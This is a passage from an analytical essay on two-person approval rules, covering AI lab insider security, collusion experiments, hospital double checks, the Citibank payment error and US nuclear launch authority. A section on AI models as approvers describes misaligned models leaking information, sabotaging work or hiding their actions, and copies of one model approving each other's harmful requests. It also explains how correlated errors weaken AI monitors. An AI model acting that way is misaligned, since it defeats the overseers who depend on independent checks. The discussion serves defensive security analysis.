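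A conspiracy of 50 is far-fetched, but the comparison shows that a limit on the total can work even if everyone with access is dishonest, as long as none of them can change it. A second approver has to be honest to be useful.

### Who counts as an insider

In its ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic promised robust controls against "basic" insiders, who have neither permanent nor temporary access to systems that process model weights. The standard does not cover threats from "sophisticated" insiders, who have permanent access or can request temporary access, or from any insider working for a state.

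The labels are misleading because they describe a person's access rather than skill. A gifted hacker in the sales department is a basic insider, and a careless researcher who may ask for the weights is a sophisticated one. Anyone who can file a request for access is by definition a sophisticated insider, so two-party control applies mainly to people Anthropic does not promise to stop under the standard. It still makes theft harder for them, but Anthropic did not claim that it made theft hard enough.

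The exclusion was new. Until 14 May 2025, Anthropic's policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic described the change as a minor revision to a footnote, and activated the ASL-3 standard the same month. RAND's SL3, by contrast, is meant to stop insiders such as disgruntled employees and makes no exception for those with authorized access. A company that meets ASL-3 therefore does not necessarily meet SL3, despite the similar names.

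A public dispute followed over the cloud companies that run Anthropic's models in their data centers. Under the standard, Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage teams. Critics argued that a senior executive at Amazon, Google or Microsoft could order staff to open a server and read the weights from its memory. They took "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff, so they thought the promise included protection against people at the cloud companies and that Anthropic was probably breaking it.

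Someone at Anthropic replied that "insider" could also include people at partner companies. On this reading, the standard did not cover people with authorized access to the weights, but it did cover partner employees who could reach the machines without that authorization. The writer believed that Anthropic was well protected against these employees. Others pointed out that some cloud hardware prevents the provider's own staff from reading customers' data. The critics answered that someone with unlimited physical access could probably defeat the protections on current machines.

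The wording supports the critics on the meaning of "insider", because the footnote that defines the two kinds is attached to the words "internal employees". It is less clear on access. People with access to "systems that process model weights" could include a technician who can open the server, but Anthropic, in its reply, took the phrase to mean authorized access to the weights themselves. The public text does not settle the technical details that determine whether a cloud executive could have taken the weights, and even the critics thought an attempt unlikely.

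Two-party control would not have helped much in this scenario, because it checks people who request access through Anthropic's software, and someone who physically opens the server makes no such request. Anthropic has to rely on the hardware and its partners' controls to stop that person, which is presumably why it requires partners to protect against their own insiders.

In its current policy, version 3.4 of July 2026, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections. It also sets out what the whole industry should do at higher levels of risk. One such level is reached when AI can fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large teams of top researchers. Anthropic recommends that developers then make a strong argument that even malicious insiders with the most access would gain no significant help in causing a catastrophe. This would probably require internal rules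 on using the models, and controls or monitoring to keep staff, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting around them.

This recommendation covers far more people than the 2025 standard, including the leadership, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. The recommendation also calls for security roughly equal to RAND's SL4 against outside thieves. Anthropic's own plan for insiders at this level includes the logging and AI analysis described earlier, which could reveal what a chief executive had done but would not require him to get anyone's approval first.

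### The cost in speed

Every approval interrupts two people, and the one who asked may have to stop work until the other answers. Anthropic said in 2023 that security can interfere with productivity but thought companies could limit the effect. Two years later it reported that its controls on code changes had not significantly slowed its engineers, partly because it used Claude to help review routine changes. It published no measurements with this claim, and the controls probably also slowed engineers less because they were lighter for less sensitive files.

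The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about stricter measures. Some said that weights could never be secure unless companies cut the number of people who had access to the low tens. Others thought this unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. They disagreed just as sharply about limits on output, which some considered extremely useful and nearly harmless to legitimate work, and others considered ineffective and very damaging to it.

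The SL3 requirements would also make some safety research harder. RAND notes that popular software for debugging models and for interpretability research, the study of how models work internally, fails these requirements because it gives users full access to the weights. Researchers would have to rebuild their tools or work in an isolated room. RAND thinks better interfaces can considerably reduce this conflict between security and research, because most people who use a model never need to read its weights.

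A company can also reduce the interruptions by making each grant of access last longer, but this weakens the protection. An engineer with a one-week grant asks for access far less often than one with a one-hour grant, but a thief who takes over his account can use that access for up to a week. If managers keep lengthening the grants to save time, they will eventually restore the standing access that the rule was meant to end.

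### When AI agents file the requests

AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks such as editing code or running experiments, can greatly increase the number of requests. Suppose an engineer who used to make two requests a day now supervises 20 agents, each of which makes two an hour. In an eight-hour day, the agents produce 320 requests. A coworker who spent two minutes on each would need more than ten hours to review them.

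Agents also make it harder to count the people involved. If an engineer starts an agent, the agent files a request and the engineer approves it, the log shows a requester and an approver, but only one person has made a decision. The company can prevent this by treating an agent and whoever started it as a single party, so that someone else has to approve. The agent also needs its own account, because if it works under the engineer's login, the log won't show which of them did what.

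When AI agents make requests on an engineer's behalf, a physical security key still ensures that a person takes part, since a program can't touch one. But if the engineer touches his key once in the morning and his agents use the open session all day, he has not considered any of their later requests. Using another AI model as the approver would remove the delay of waiting for a person, but then the company would need a reason to trust that model's judgment.

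Anthropic's current policy already includes AI systems among the insiders whose behavior the company plans to monitor. To keep them from sabotaging a developer's work, the policy recommends some combination of measures that may include dividing up and restricting their access, reviewing code and monitoring their activity. Restricting access also reduces the number of approvals needed. An agent that can test a model through a narrow interface, without ever reading the weights, doesn't need a person to approve each test. The company can then save its approvers' attention for the few requests that could do lasting harm, such as a full copy of the weights, a change to the code that guards them or the release of a new model.

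## When the second person fails to check the first

A two-person rule protects best when the two people's failures are independent. Often they are not, even when the two are equals and nobody above them has ordered anything improper. They may agree to break the rule, each may leave the checking to the other, or both may make the same mistake.

### How correlation weakens the second approval

Suppose that each of two people would misuse their access with probability *p*, and that *r* is the correlation between their conduct. If *r* is 0, one person's dishonesty gives no information about the other's. If *r* is 1, they always act alike. The probability that both would misuse their access is

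*p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*)

The first term is the chance that two independent people would both misuse their access, and the second is the risk that correlation adds. With *p* at 1 percent, both would do so in 1 case in 10,000 when *r* = 0, and in about 11 in 10,000 when *r* = 0.1. The table below gives the number of such pairs in a million.

| Correlation *r* | *p* = 1 percent | *p* = 0.1 percent |
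|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1,090 | 101 |
| 0.5 | 5,050 | about 500 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 1,000 |

When *p* is small and *r* is not, the joint risk is close to *r* times *p*. If *p* is 1 percent, adding a second person cuts the risk a hundredfold when the two are independent, but only about ninefold when *r* = 0.1. Screening also achieves less when the two are not independent. Reducing *p* from 1 percent to 0.1 percent makes joint misuse a hundred times rarer among independent pairs, but only about eleven times rarer when *r* = 0.1.

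The same formula works for honest mistakes if *p* is the chance that each person would accept a wrong entry. But it assumes that people are as honest and careful in pairs as they are alone.

### Collusion in the laboratory

A cashier who wants to defraud a bank that requires two approvals needs a colleague's help, as Angelovski, Marazzi and Szekely (2024) point out. Asking is risky because a colleague who refuses may also report the request. The experiments below mostly leave out this recruitment stage, because the researchers choose the pairs and both members know from the start that they can profit together.

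In *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, Schikora (2011) tested whether a second official makes bribery harder. In his game, a client could send an official up to 12 units of money, which the experimenter tripled. An official who kept the money could then do the client a corrupt favor. The favor earned the client 16 units, cost the official 4, and cost "the public" 24, which came out of other participants' earnings or a donation to Doctors Without Borders. A purely selfish official would keep the bribe and do nothing, so the client had to trust the official to return the favor.

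In some sessions one official decided alone, and in others two had to agree. The two officials first chose separately. If they disagreed, each saw the other's choice and chose again, and if they disagreed again, they could exchange messages for a minute. If they still did not agree, the honest option took effect, so either official could veto the deal. The 192 participants played at the University of Munich's laboratory and kept the same partners for ten rounds.

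Corrupt deals succeeded 25 percent of the time with one official. If two officials had decided independently, each as willing as a single official, the rate would have fallen to about 6 percent. Instead, it rose to 47 percent when each official received the full tripled bribe and to 42 percent when they split it.

Even perfect correlation can't explain this increase, because the joint probability in the formula never exceeds *p*. Deciding together seems to have made the officials themselves more willing. Schikora thinks pairs were better at seeing how to earn more over ten rounds. They rewarded large bribes more often than single officials did, which encouraged the client to keep paying.

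The veto did little to protect an honest official from a persuasive partner. When the two officials first disagreed about the favor, they eventually granted it in 73 percent of cases with full bribes and 53 percent with split bribes. Only about 12 percent of their messages mentioned harm to others, and in most conversations where someone raised it, a message in favor of cooperating with the briber followed.

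*The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle* (Horten, 2018), a student's seminar paper at the University of Passau, reviews two experiments with different results. In one, conducted in China and Germany, Frank and colleagues put groups of three on both sides of the bribe and let the members talk. They found no reduction in corruption. In the other, Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch required two people on the paying side to agree on a bribe without talking to each other. This requirement made no difference when they played once, but reduced bribes when they played repeatedly.

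Horten suspected that communication explained the conflict and tested this with 177 participants. A bribe worked only if both officials accepted it, and in half of the conditions they could chat for 30 seconds first. Individual officials accepted 50 percent of the time without the chat and 52 percent with it, but the share of bribes that both accepted rose from 25 to 41 percent. By the formula above, the correlation between their decisions rose from about zero to nearly 0.6.

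Chatting also raised joint refusals by the officials from 25 to 38 percent. This suggests that talking mainly made the two officials more likely to make the same choice, whatever it was. The experiment was small, rewarded participants with snacks, and represented the harm to society by tearing up a blank sheet of paper, so the exact numbers deserve little weight.

Communication probably explains only part of the conflict. Even Horten's officials who chatted jointly took fewer bribes than one official would have at the same individual rate, whereas Schikora's pairs took more than his single officials. This may be because Schikora's pairs stayed together for ten rounds, while Horten reshuffled the groups every round. If so, rotating approvers would help, in addition to limiting private contact between them. A company can't ban contact altogether, since an approver sometimes has to question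 the person making a request.

### How one person's lie invites another

*The collaborative roots of corruption* (Weisel and Shalvi, 2015) studied a situation closer to that of a maker and a checker, in which the second person sees what the first has entered. The first player rolled a die in private and reported the number. The second player saw the report, rolled another die in private and reported the result. If the reports matched, each player earned that number in euros, so two sixes paid €6 each. If the reports differed, neither earned anything. Each pair played 20 rounds.

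Honest players would report matching rolls about 17 percent of the time. The 20 pairs reported matches in 81.5 percent of rounds, compared with 55 percent for people who rolled both dice alone. Half of the second players reported a match in every round, including all five whose partners reported only sixes but only five of the other fifteen. One player's obvious lying seems to have encouraged the other to lie.

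Reported matches fell sharply, to about 42 percent, when second players received a fixed €1 per round whatever they reported. This supports the common practice of not letting approvers share in the gains from what they approve, but it also shows the practice's limits, because these players still lied to benefit a stranger. A British replication also found more reported matches when both players stood to gain.

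These second players had no duty to check anything and could not see the first player's die. A bank's checker can compare the entry with the instruction it is based on, and can lose her job for releasing a false entry. The experiment therefore measures how readily people join in a lie that nobody can detect, and is much weaker evidence of how often they would fail to carry out an assigned check.

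*Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) pooled 123 experimental treatments with 10,923 participants, all without detection or punishment. On a scale from 0 (honest reporting) to 100 (lying for the largest possible gain), groups averaged about 36. They lied more in laboratories than in the field and less when a lie hurt a third party. In repeated games, people lied more when their partners did, and lying increased over time.

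Weisel and Shalvi had found more lying when both players had an equal stake, but in the pooled data it made no difference whether partners earned the same amount. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, argued that even simple coin-flip experiments on lying differ too much to combine meaningfully. It was criticizing an earlier analysis of individual dishonesty, but Leib and colleagues adapted that analysis's measure to groups, so their average of 36 is a poor guide to any particular workplace. The finding that partners influence each other is more secure, since it rests on many versions of one die-rolling game.

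Needing a partner may even make wrongdoing more attractive. In *Easier Together* (Verbel, 2024), participants played games with equivalent outcomes and were more willing to take part in bribery, which takes two people, than to embezzle alone. *Preventing Corruption by Promoting Trust* (Lambsdorff, 2015) criticizes anti-corruption measures that can be costly, ineffective or counterproductive, and includes the four-eyes principle among its six examples.

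The experiments are a weak reason to remove the second lock from a vault, though. Schikora's officials received an offer from outside, shared the proceeds and could not report each other. An employee who wants to rob a vault has to propose it herself to a colleague who can report her.

If dishonesty spreads between partners, an organization benefits from stopping it early. Leib, writing in *Scientific American*, suggests that managers act on small deceptions and adopt policies that forgive people who report a scheme they joined. Forgiveness is especially useful under a two-person rule because it gives each conspirator a reason to fear that the other will report them.

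### Why a second guard can make the first one careless

Two honest people can also both fail because each relies on the other. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, included this point in a wider argument against redundancy in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many people wanted more guards at nuclear facilities, but Sagan argued that adding them could reduce security.

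His argument begins with common-cause failures, in which one event disables all the backup parts that engineers assumed would fail separately. An added part can also cause a failure, as when an added guard is a thief. If one guard in a thousand would help steal nuclear material, a force of ten has about a 1 percent chance of including at least one such guard, and a force of 100 has nearly a 10 percent chance.

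Sagan's second concern was shirking. People who know that others are watching the same door tend to watch it less carefully, and each can later assume that someone else should have raised the alarm. His last concern was overconfidence, because managers who believe the extra guards have made a site safer may take risks they would otherwise have avoided.

The argument about common causes applies fully only where one corrupt guard can do the damage alone, and under a two-person rule it takes two. In a force of 100, the chance of including at least two corrupt guards is about half a percent if they are independent, roughly a twentieth of the chance of including at least one. But the chance of including two grows faster with the size of the pool, and is about a hundred times higher with 100 people than with ten. An AI company that lets any of 100 engineers approve a colleague's request therefore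 gives up much of the rule's benefit, especially if the person asking can choose who approves. If software picks the approver at random, two corrupt colleagues are less likely to be paired.

Two people can do worse than one if having a checker makes the first person less careful. Shirking by the checker isn't enough on its own, since even a lazy checker catches something. Suppose an employee working alone makes a serious error in 1 percent of payments, and a checker would catch half of those errors. If the employee stays as careful as before, the checker cuts the error rate to 0.5 percent. But if the employee relaxes and makes errors in 3 percent of payments, 1.5 percent get through, which is worse than having no checker. A checker this weak helps only if the first person's error rate less than doubles.

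Researchers who study organizations with unusually good safety records give a more favorable account of redundancy. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes flight operations on American aircraft carriers, where crew members constantly watch each other's work and even the most junior person on deck must halt operations if they see a danger. This is evidence that overlapping checks can work among people who train together, can see what is happening and have a clear duty to speak up. The Air Force's definition of a valid nuclear team includes similar conditions. Most software approvals meet few of them, because the approver sees only the request.

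Checking can also make the checker look worse to the person being checked. Karg, Kim and colleagues (2022) assigned participants to leaders who could verify the participants' reports of their own performance. Participants saw the leaders who checked less often as more moral, trustworthy and competent, and trusted them more in a later game with money. The checkers in this study were superiors, but an equal who works beside the same person every day probably has at least as much reason to seem trusting.

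### Double checks in hospitals

Hospitals offer some of the best evidence on whether a second check catches honest errors. Many require two nurses to check certain medicines before giving them to a patient. Koyama and colleagues, in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020), reviewed 13 studies and found too little evidence to conclude that two checks led to fewer errors or less harm than one. Most of the studies that compared double with single checking did not establish whether the second nurse had checked independently.

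In an independent check, the second nurse reads the prescription and works out the dose before learning the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse tells the second the answer beforehand, for example by holding up a syringe and asking whether 5 milliliters looks right. The second nurse then only has to agree, and she is likely to repeat any mistake the first nurse made in reading the prescription.

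*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook and colleagues, 2021) measured the difference in a children's hospital. Observers followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses, and a reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose compared the observations with the patients' records. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. The nurses made an independent check for 36 of these, or 1 percent, a primed check for 92.5 percent, and an incomplete check or none for the rest.

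Among doses that policy required to be double-checked, the difference in error rates between those that were and those that weren't was not statistically significant. The estimate slightly favored checking, but was compatible with anything from a worthwhile reduction in errors to a modest increase. Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

Results were better when nurses chose to double-check a dose without having to, with 29 percent lower odds of an error. These nurses may ask for help when they have a specific doubt, so the colleague knows what to look for. But the researchers did not assign the checks at random, so careful nurses may have asked more often.

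This evidence shows that a rule demanding two checks rarely produces two independent ones, but 36 cases are far too few to tell whether independent checks fail. Software can enforce some of that independence. For example, a bank could have its checker type the amount and account number from the customer's instruction before the screen shows what the maker entered, and then compare the two entries automatically.

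### Three approvals at Citibank

On 11 August 2020 Citibank meant to pay about $7.8 million in interest to lenders to Revlon, a cosmetics company, but sent them almost $900 million, nearly all of it the bank's own money. Three people had approved the payment under what the bank called a "six-eye" procedure, and none of them stood to gain from it.

Judge Jesse Furman's 2021 opinion in the lawsuit that followed explains how the mistake happened. Citibank administered the loan, and some lenders were exchanging their share of it for a new one. The easiest way to record this in the bank's loan software was to enter it as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, but send the principal to an internal account so that it never left the bank. To do that, an employee had to select the internal account in three fields, labeled "front", "fund" and "principal".

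The maker, a contractor in India, filled in only the field labeled "principal". The checker, another contractor there, reviewed the entry and passed it on. The final approver, a Citibank manager in Delaware, also believed that this field was enough and approved the payment. The software displayed a warning that money would leave the bank but did not give the amount. Since the bank did intend to send out interest, the warning gave them little reason to stop.

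Nobody at Citibank noticed the mistake until the next day. Some lenders returned the money, but others refused to give back about $500 million. Judge Furman ruled that they could keep it, but an appeals court reversed him in 2022.

Each person may have been quite unlikely to make a random typing error, and together the three would have caught most such errors. But all three had the same mistaken belief about how the software worked, so for this error the correlation in the formula was close to 1. A fourth colleague with the same belief would also have approved the payment.

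Checking the result would have been more useful than checking the entry again. If the software had shown the total about to leave the bank, a reviewer who knew nothing about the three fields could have seen that it was more than a hundred times the interest due. Such a reviewer needs to get the expected figure from a separate source, such as the interest calculation, because a figure taken from the maker's screen would repeat any mistake there.

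### AI models as approvers

A company might use an AI model as the second approver, especially when other AI models make the requests. If the requester and approver are copies of the same model, with the same weights and training data, they may still give different answers because of random variation in generating text or because they have different instructions or information. But they are likely to share any gap in knowledge or habit of misjudgment, as the three people at Citibank shared a belief about the software.

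Two copies of the same model are closer to one approver than to two. If the model wrongly approves 1 percent of dangerous requests and the correlation between the copies' errors is 0.9, both copies will approve about 0.9 percent of dangerous requests. The second copy removes only about a tenth of the risk, although the log shows two approvals.

Copies may also share a motive. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix et al., 2026) argues that organizations should treat an AI model with authorized access as a possible insider, because it could leak information, sabotage work or try to hide what it has done. The paper notes that researchers have seen early forms of such behavior mostly in controlled tests, which don't establish that models will behave this way in use. But if training gave a model a goal its developers did not intend, every copy presumably has that goal, and a copy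 asked to approve another's harmful act might see nothing wrong with it. One copy would not have to recruit the other, as a human conspirator would.

Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions and other tasks. In one set of results, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Two models guessing at random among three wrong answers would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same basic design had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models tended to make the same errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

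Goel and colleagues found a similar trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). As models became more capable, their mistakes became more alike. Models acting as judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after accounting for differences in ability. This matters for approval because a company would naturally choose the most capable model available as its checker.

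Both papers tested models on questions and grading tasks, and agreeing on a wrong exam answer is different from agreeing to release dangerous code. Two models could share many factual errors and still notice different signs of sabotage. Human approvers also have correlated blind spots, and a persuasive request can get approval from either a person or a model.

A company can measure the correlation between its own approvers' errors instead of inferring it from exams. Suppose it sends two models the same 1,000 deliberately bad requests, and each approves ten. If their errors were independent, they would both approve the same request about once in ten such tests. If six of the ten requests that each approves are the same, the correlation is about 0.6, and the second model has stopped only four of the ten bad requests that the first let through.

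## Why a two-person rule does not bind the person who commands both people

Approvers who are honest, careful and independent of each other can still let a harmful act through if the person who wants it is the one they work for. The argument for this has four premises, in which "leadership" means the person or small group in charge of the approvers:

1. A two-person rule blocks an act only if an approver withholds consent.
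2. The leadership chooses the approvers, instructs them and can replace them.
3. Approvers check whether an act is authorized, and the leadership decides what is authorized.
4. The leadership can change the rule.

The rule alone does not stop the leadership, but an approver may still refuse. The rule gives her the opportunity, and her reason comes from something else, such as a law against the act, her conscience, or fear of a later trial.

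The first premise describes how the rule works. The other three describe separate ways around a reluctant approver, and a leader may need only one of them. For example, if he can't change the rule, he may still be able to dismiss the approver who invokes it.

The American procedure for launching nuclear weapons is a hard test of the argument, because officers have a legal duty to refuse unlawful orders and the Constitution gives the power to declare war to Congress, whose members the president cannot dismiss.

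### Sole authority began as a check on generals

The president's exclusive power to order the use of nuclear weapons, usually called sole authority, grew out of Harry Truman's wish to keep the decision away from the military. Truman had little to do with the order to bomb Hiroshima. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project that built the bomb, drafted the order, and the secretary of war and the Army chief of staff approved it. Groves later described Truman's part as "one of noninterference", according to Knight-Boyle.

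On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Groves reported that a third bomb would be ready in about a week. The chief of staff, George Marshall, wrote back by hand that nobody was to release it over Japan "without express authority from the President". Truman told his cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible.

In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, President Truman refused to give the military custody of atomic bombs because he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop one. That September, the National Security Council adopted a policy that the president decides whether to use atomic weapons "when he considers such decision to be required".

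Sole authority and the two-person rule therefore both guard against officers who act without orders, but neither requires the president to get anyone's agreement.

For a short time, a US president did need someone else's agreement to use atomic weapons. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, the United States and Britain promised not to use them against a third country without each other's consent. This made the British government something like an outside approver, because the president could not appoint, instruct or dismiss it. The arrangement ended when Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which cut off nuclear cooperation between the two countries.

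In 1950 the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, asked President Truman for a written promise of consultation. Truman refused and stated only his "desire" to keep him informed. Eisenhower later agreed to consult Britain, but only as the "circumstances at the time" allowed, and in 1962 the United States and Britain declared that they would consult their NATO allies "if time permits". A president who decides for himself whether there is time can keep all these promises without consulting anyone.

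Presidents have also changed who else may launch. In the late 1950s Eisenhower gave some commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons if an attack came and they could not reach him in time. Standing orders from 1957 to 1968 called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. Johnson narrowed those orders in 1968 after all the advisers at a meeting recommended it, and later administrations withdrew the remaining advance authority. The first documentary evidence of the practice appeared in 1998.

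This history supports the fourth premise. Presidents repeatedly rewrote the launch rules, sometimes secretly. As Knight-Boyle points out, a future president could cancel any restraint that an earlier one adopted by executive action.

### The path of an order

Suppose the president decides to use a nuclear weapon when no attack on the United States is under way. A military aide who is always near him carries the "football", a briefcase containing prepared strike options and secure communications equipment. The president calls a command center and proves his identity with a code printed on a card nicknamed the "biscuit".

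The officer in charge of the center would normally convene a conference of advisers, probably including the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the head of Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear operations. The president does not have to consult them, and he can give the order even if they all object. The center can send the launch message about a minute after he gives the order.

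The chairman's role shows how little formal power these advisers have. In a 2021 memorandum to Congress, General Mark Milley, then the chairman, wrote that he would help authenticate a launch order and make sure that the president was "fully informed". But he placed himself in the "chain of communication", not the chain of command. The Congressional Research Service, which provides research to American lawmakers, explains that the president needs nobody's agreement and that neither the military nor Congress can overrule him. The chairman, though the nation's highest-ranking officer, has nothing comparable to the key that a missile officer can refuse to turn.

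A missile officer can confirm only that a launch order is genuine, not whether it answers an attack or starts a war. Peter Feaver, a political scientist who has studied nuclear command, told senators in 2017 that officers presume an order is legal if it comes through the chain of command.

In late 1973, while Richard Nixon was president, Major Harold Hering was training for a Minuteman missile crew in California and asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from training. When he could not get a satisfactory answer, he requested other duties, but the Air Force discharged him in 1975 for "failure to demonstrate acceptable qualities of leadership". At a board of inquiry, the Air Force argued that a launch officer does not need to know whether an order is lawful, and Hering replied that he did need to know because he was a human being.

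Hering later insisted that he would have obeyed, though with a troubled conscience if nobody had explained the checks on the president. General Russell Dougherty, however, recalled that Hering had always attached conditions to his willingness to launch. The Air Force had a practical reason to worry about such conditions, since an enemy might doubt that the United States would retaliate if each crew first had to satisfy itself that the president was of sound mind. But the case still supports the second and third premises, because the Air Force treated the decision behind an order as not the approver's concern and replaced an approver who disagreed.

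### What officers could refuse

Officers have a duty to disobey unlawful orders, which gives them grounds for refusal that do not come from the president. General Robert Kehler, who led Strategic Command from 2011 to 2013, told senators at a 2017 hearing that the military "does not blindly follow orders" (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, 2019). A nuclear strike, like any other attack, must be militarily necessary, distinguish military targets from civilians, and not cause civilian harm out of proportion to its military purpose. Kehler said that he and other senior leaders had been responsible for applying these principles to nuclear orders.

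Kehler told Knight-Boyle in 2025 that if a president had called him without warning to ask for a strike, he would first have asked his own operations center what was going on. He would then have considered whether the circumstances were extreme and vital national interests were at stake. If not, he said, the officers should tell the president that they needed more information rather than simply say "no." He could not imagine them answering "You got it, boss" to an illegal order, although he granted that it was theoretically possible.

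Feaver also expected delay, because a president who wanted to start a nuclear war would need many people to cooperate, and they would ask questions. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner on the Joint Staff, said a president can't start such a war just because he feels like it.

This evidence weakens the third premise. The president does not fully control what is authorized, because the law excludes some orders and senior officers know it. A more accurate premise would be that the leadership decides what is authorized within the limits of the law as the approvers understand them.

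Those limits constrain a president least in wartime. Weaver was not very worried that a president might go mad in peacetime, but he saw little protection against one who was erratic during a war. For example, he considered a strike that would kill 7 million Russian civilians but save 170 million Americans proportionate and therefore legal. The president would have to show a lawyer that the strike would save those Americans. But under the pressure of war, an officer may find it hard to reject such a forecast, and a court could examine it only afterwards.

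The penalties also favor obedience. An officer who disobeys a lawful order can face up to five years in prison in peacetime and death in wartime. An officer who refuses an order he thinks is unlawful therefore risks these penalties if he has misread the law. The Congressional Research Service expects questions about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal.

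It is also unclear what would happen after a refusal. At the 2017 hearing, a senator asked Kehler about a president who ignored a military lawyer's advice that an order was illegal. According to Singh's *Unchecked and Unbalanced?* (2018), Kehler replied that this would be a "very interesting constitutional situation". The Los Angeles Times opinion article *No single person should have the power to launch nuclear weapons* (2026) expresses doubt that refusal could restrain a president who was prepared to fire and replace anyone in his way.

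Senior officials have twice tried to create their own check on the president. In 1974 Nixon's secretary of defense, James Schlesinger, thought the president had become erratic. He told military officials to get approval from him or the secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, if Nixon ordered a nuclear launch. After the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told officers in the nuclear command system to call him if Donald Trump ordered a launch.

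Schlesinger's instruction amounted to a two-person rule for the president, while Milley's was closer to a request for notice. Neither man had the authority to bind the president, and Knight-Boyle notes that subordinates would not have been obliged to follow either instruction. Since neither president ordered a launch, nobody knows whether subordinates would have followed them. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman, an international relations scholar and a law professor, argued in 2017 that a safeguard is unreliable if it depends on military disobedience without clear legal backing. Such a safeguard is also risky because an unelected general who can quietly block a reckless order can block a justified one too.

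### How much each extra person reduces the risk

A simple model shows why the same number of people can be a strong barrier to a rogue officer and a weak one to a president. Let *q* be the probability that a leader wants a harmful act done, and *s* the probability that a given subordinate would obey. If the act requires *n* subordinates, and each decides independently, it happens with probability

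*q* · *s*ⁿ

The table below gives the share of the original risk, *q*, that remains.

| Chance that each person obeys | One person | Two people | Ten people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 100 percent | 100 percent | 100 percent |
| 99 percent | 99 percent | 98 percent | 90 percent |
| 90 percent | 90 percent | 81 percent | 35 percent |
| 50 percent | 50 percent | 25 percent | 0.1 percent |

Requiring more people to carry out an order does not check the leader who gives it if they all always obey, and the same is true of machines that always obey. If each person independently obeys nine times in ten, requiring a second person only lowers the chance that the order is carried out from 90% to 81%, while requiring ten people lowers it to about 35%.

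For a rogue officer, *s* is the chance that a colleague would join him. Training, law and self-interest push the colleague to refuse, so *s* might be 1 percent, and requiring a colleague's cooperation would then remove 99 percent of the risk. When the order comes from the president, the same training and laws push the colleague to comply unless she is convinced the order is illegal.

The model also assumes that every person has a veto, but members of missile crews do not, because two of a squadron's five crews are enough to launch. If each of the ten officers obeys with probability 0.9, both members of a given crew obey 81 percent of the time, and the chance that at least two crews vote to launch is 99.4 percent. If each officer had a veto, the chance of a launch would be 35 percent. Counting everyone who handles an order therefore exaggerates how many people could stop it. The few who could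 are mostly senior people whom the president knows.

The check is weaker still if the president can replace people who refuse. If each person independently has a chance *s* of obeying, and he can try up to *k* people in the same post, the chance that one of them will obey is 1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ. With *s* at 50 percent and three people to try, this is 87.5 percent. If two posts must both agree, he succeeds 77 percent of the time when he can try three people in each, compared with 25 percent when he can try only one.

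In October 1973, Nixon had to go through three officials to dismiss Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general, Elliot Richardson, refused and resigned, and so did his deputy, William Ruckelshaus. The solicitor general, Robert Bork, then fired Cox, but Singh judges that the crisis did irreparable harm to Nixon's presidency.

A leader can also change the approvers before he needs them. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*, an article from shortly before the 2026 midterm elections, notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced he would cut the number of generals and admirals by 20 percent. Such a cut need not favor the most obedient officers, but it shows how far the leadership can reshape the senior ranks before anyone refuses an order.

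### When refusals come together

The subordinates probably do not decide independently, because they have similar training, hear the same briefing and may rely on the same lawyers. The president can also influence all of them at once through the reason he gives for a strike, or by ordering it when it seems easier to justify.

Suppose that in 80 percent of the cases in which a president wants a harmful strike, the strike looks justified and everyone obeys. In the other 20 percent it looks doubtful, and each person has a 50 percent chance of obeying. The average person then obeys 90 percent of the time. If each person had a separate 90 percent chance of obeying every order, two people would leave 81 percent of the risk and ten would leave 35 percent. Here, two leave 85 percent and ten leave about 80 percent. Adding more people can never bring the risk below 80 percent, because nobody objects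 to the orders that look justified.

Correlated decisions can also help stop a launch. If an officer at the command center balks and calls the head of Strategic Command, her doubts may make him more willing to question the order. Among the missile crews, only a shared refusal is likely to matter, because scattered ones rarely stop a launch. If each of the ten officers in a squadron obeyed with probability 0.9, the launch would fail 10 percent of the time if they always acted alike, but only 0.6 percent of the time if they decided independently. But crews in separate bunkers, each with the same short message, have little chance to form a shared objection.

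The model also treats *q* as fixed, although subordinates can change the leader's mind. Kehler's questions would work mainly this way, because a president who has to explain himself may reconsider or settle for a conventional strike. If he expects a refusal, he may never give the order. The officers' greatest influence may therefore come before anyone has formally obeyed or refused, and no record of keys or codes would show it. But this influence depends on the president being willing to listen, and the kind of president who worries the critics is the least likely to do so.

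### Giving cabinet officers a say

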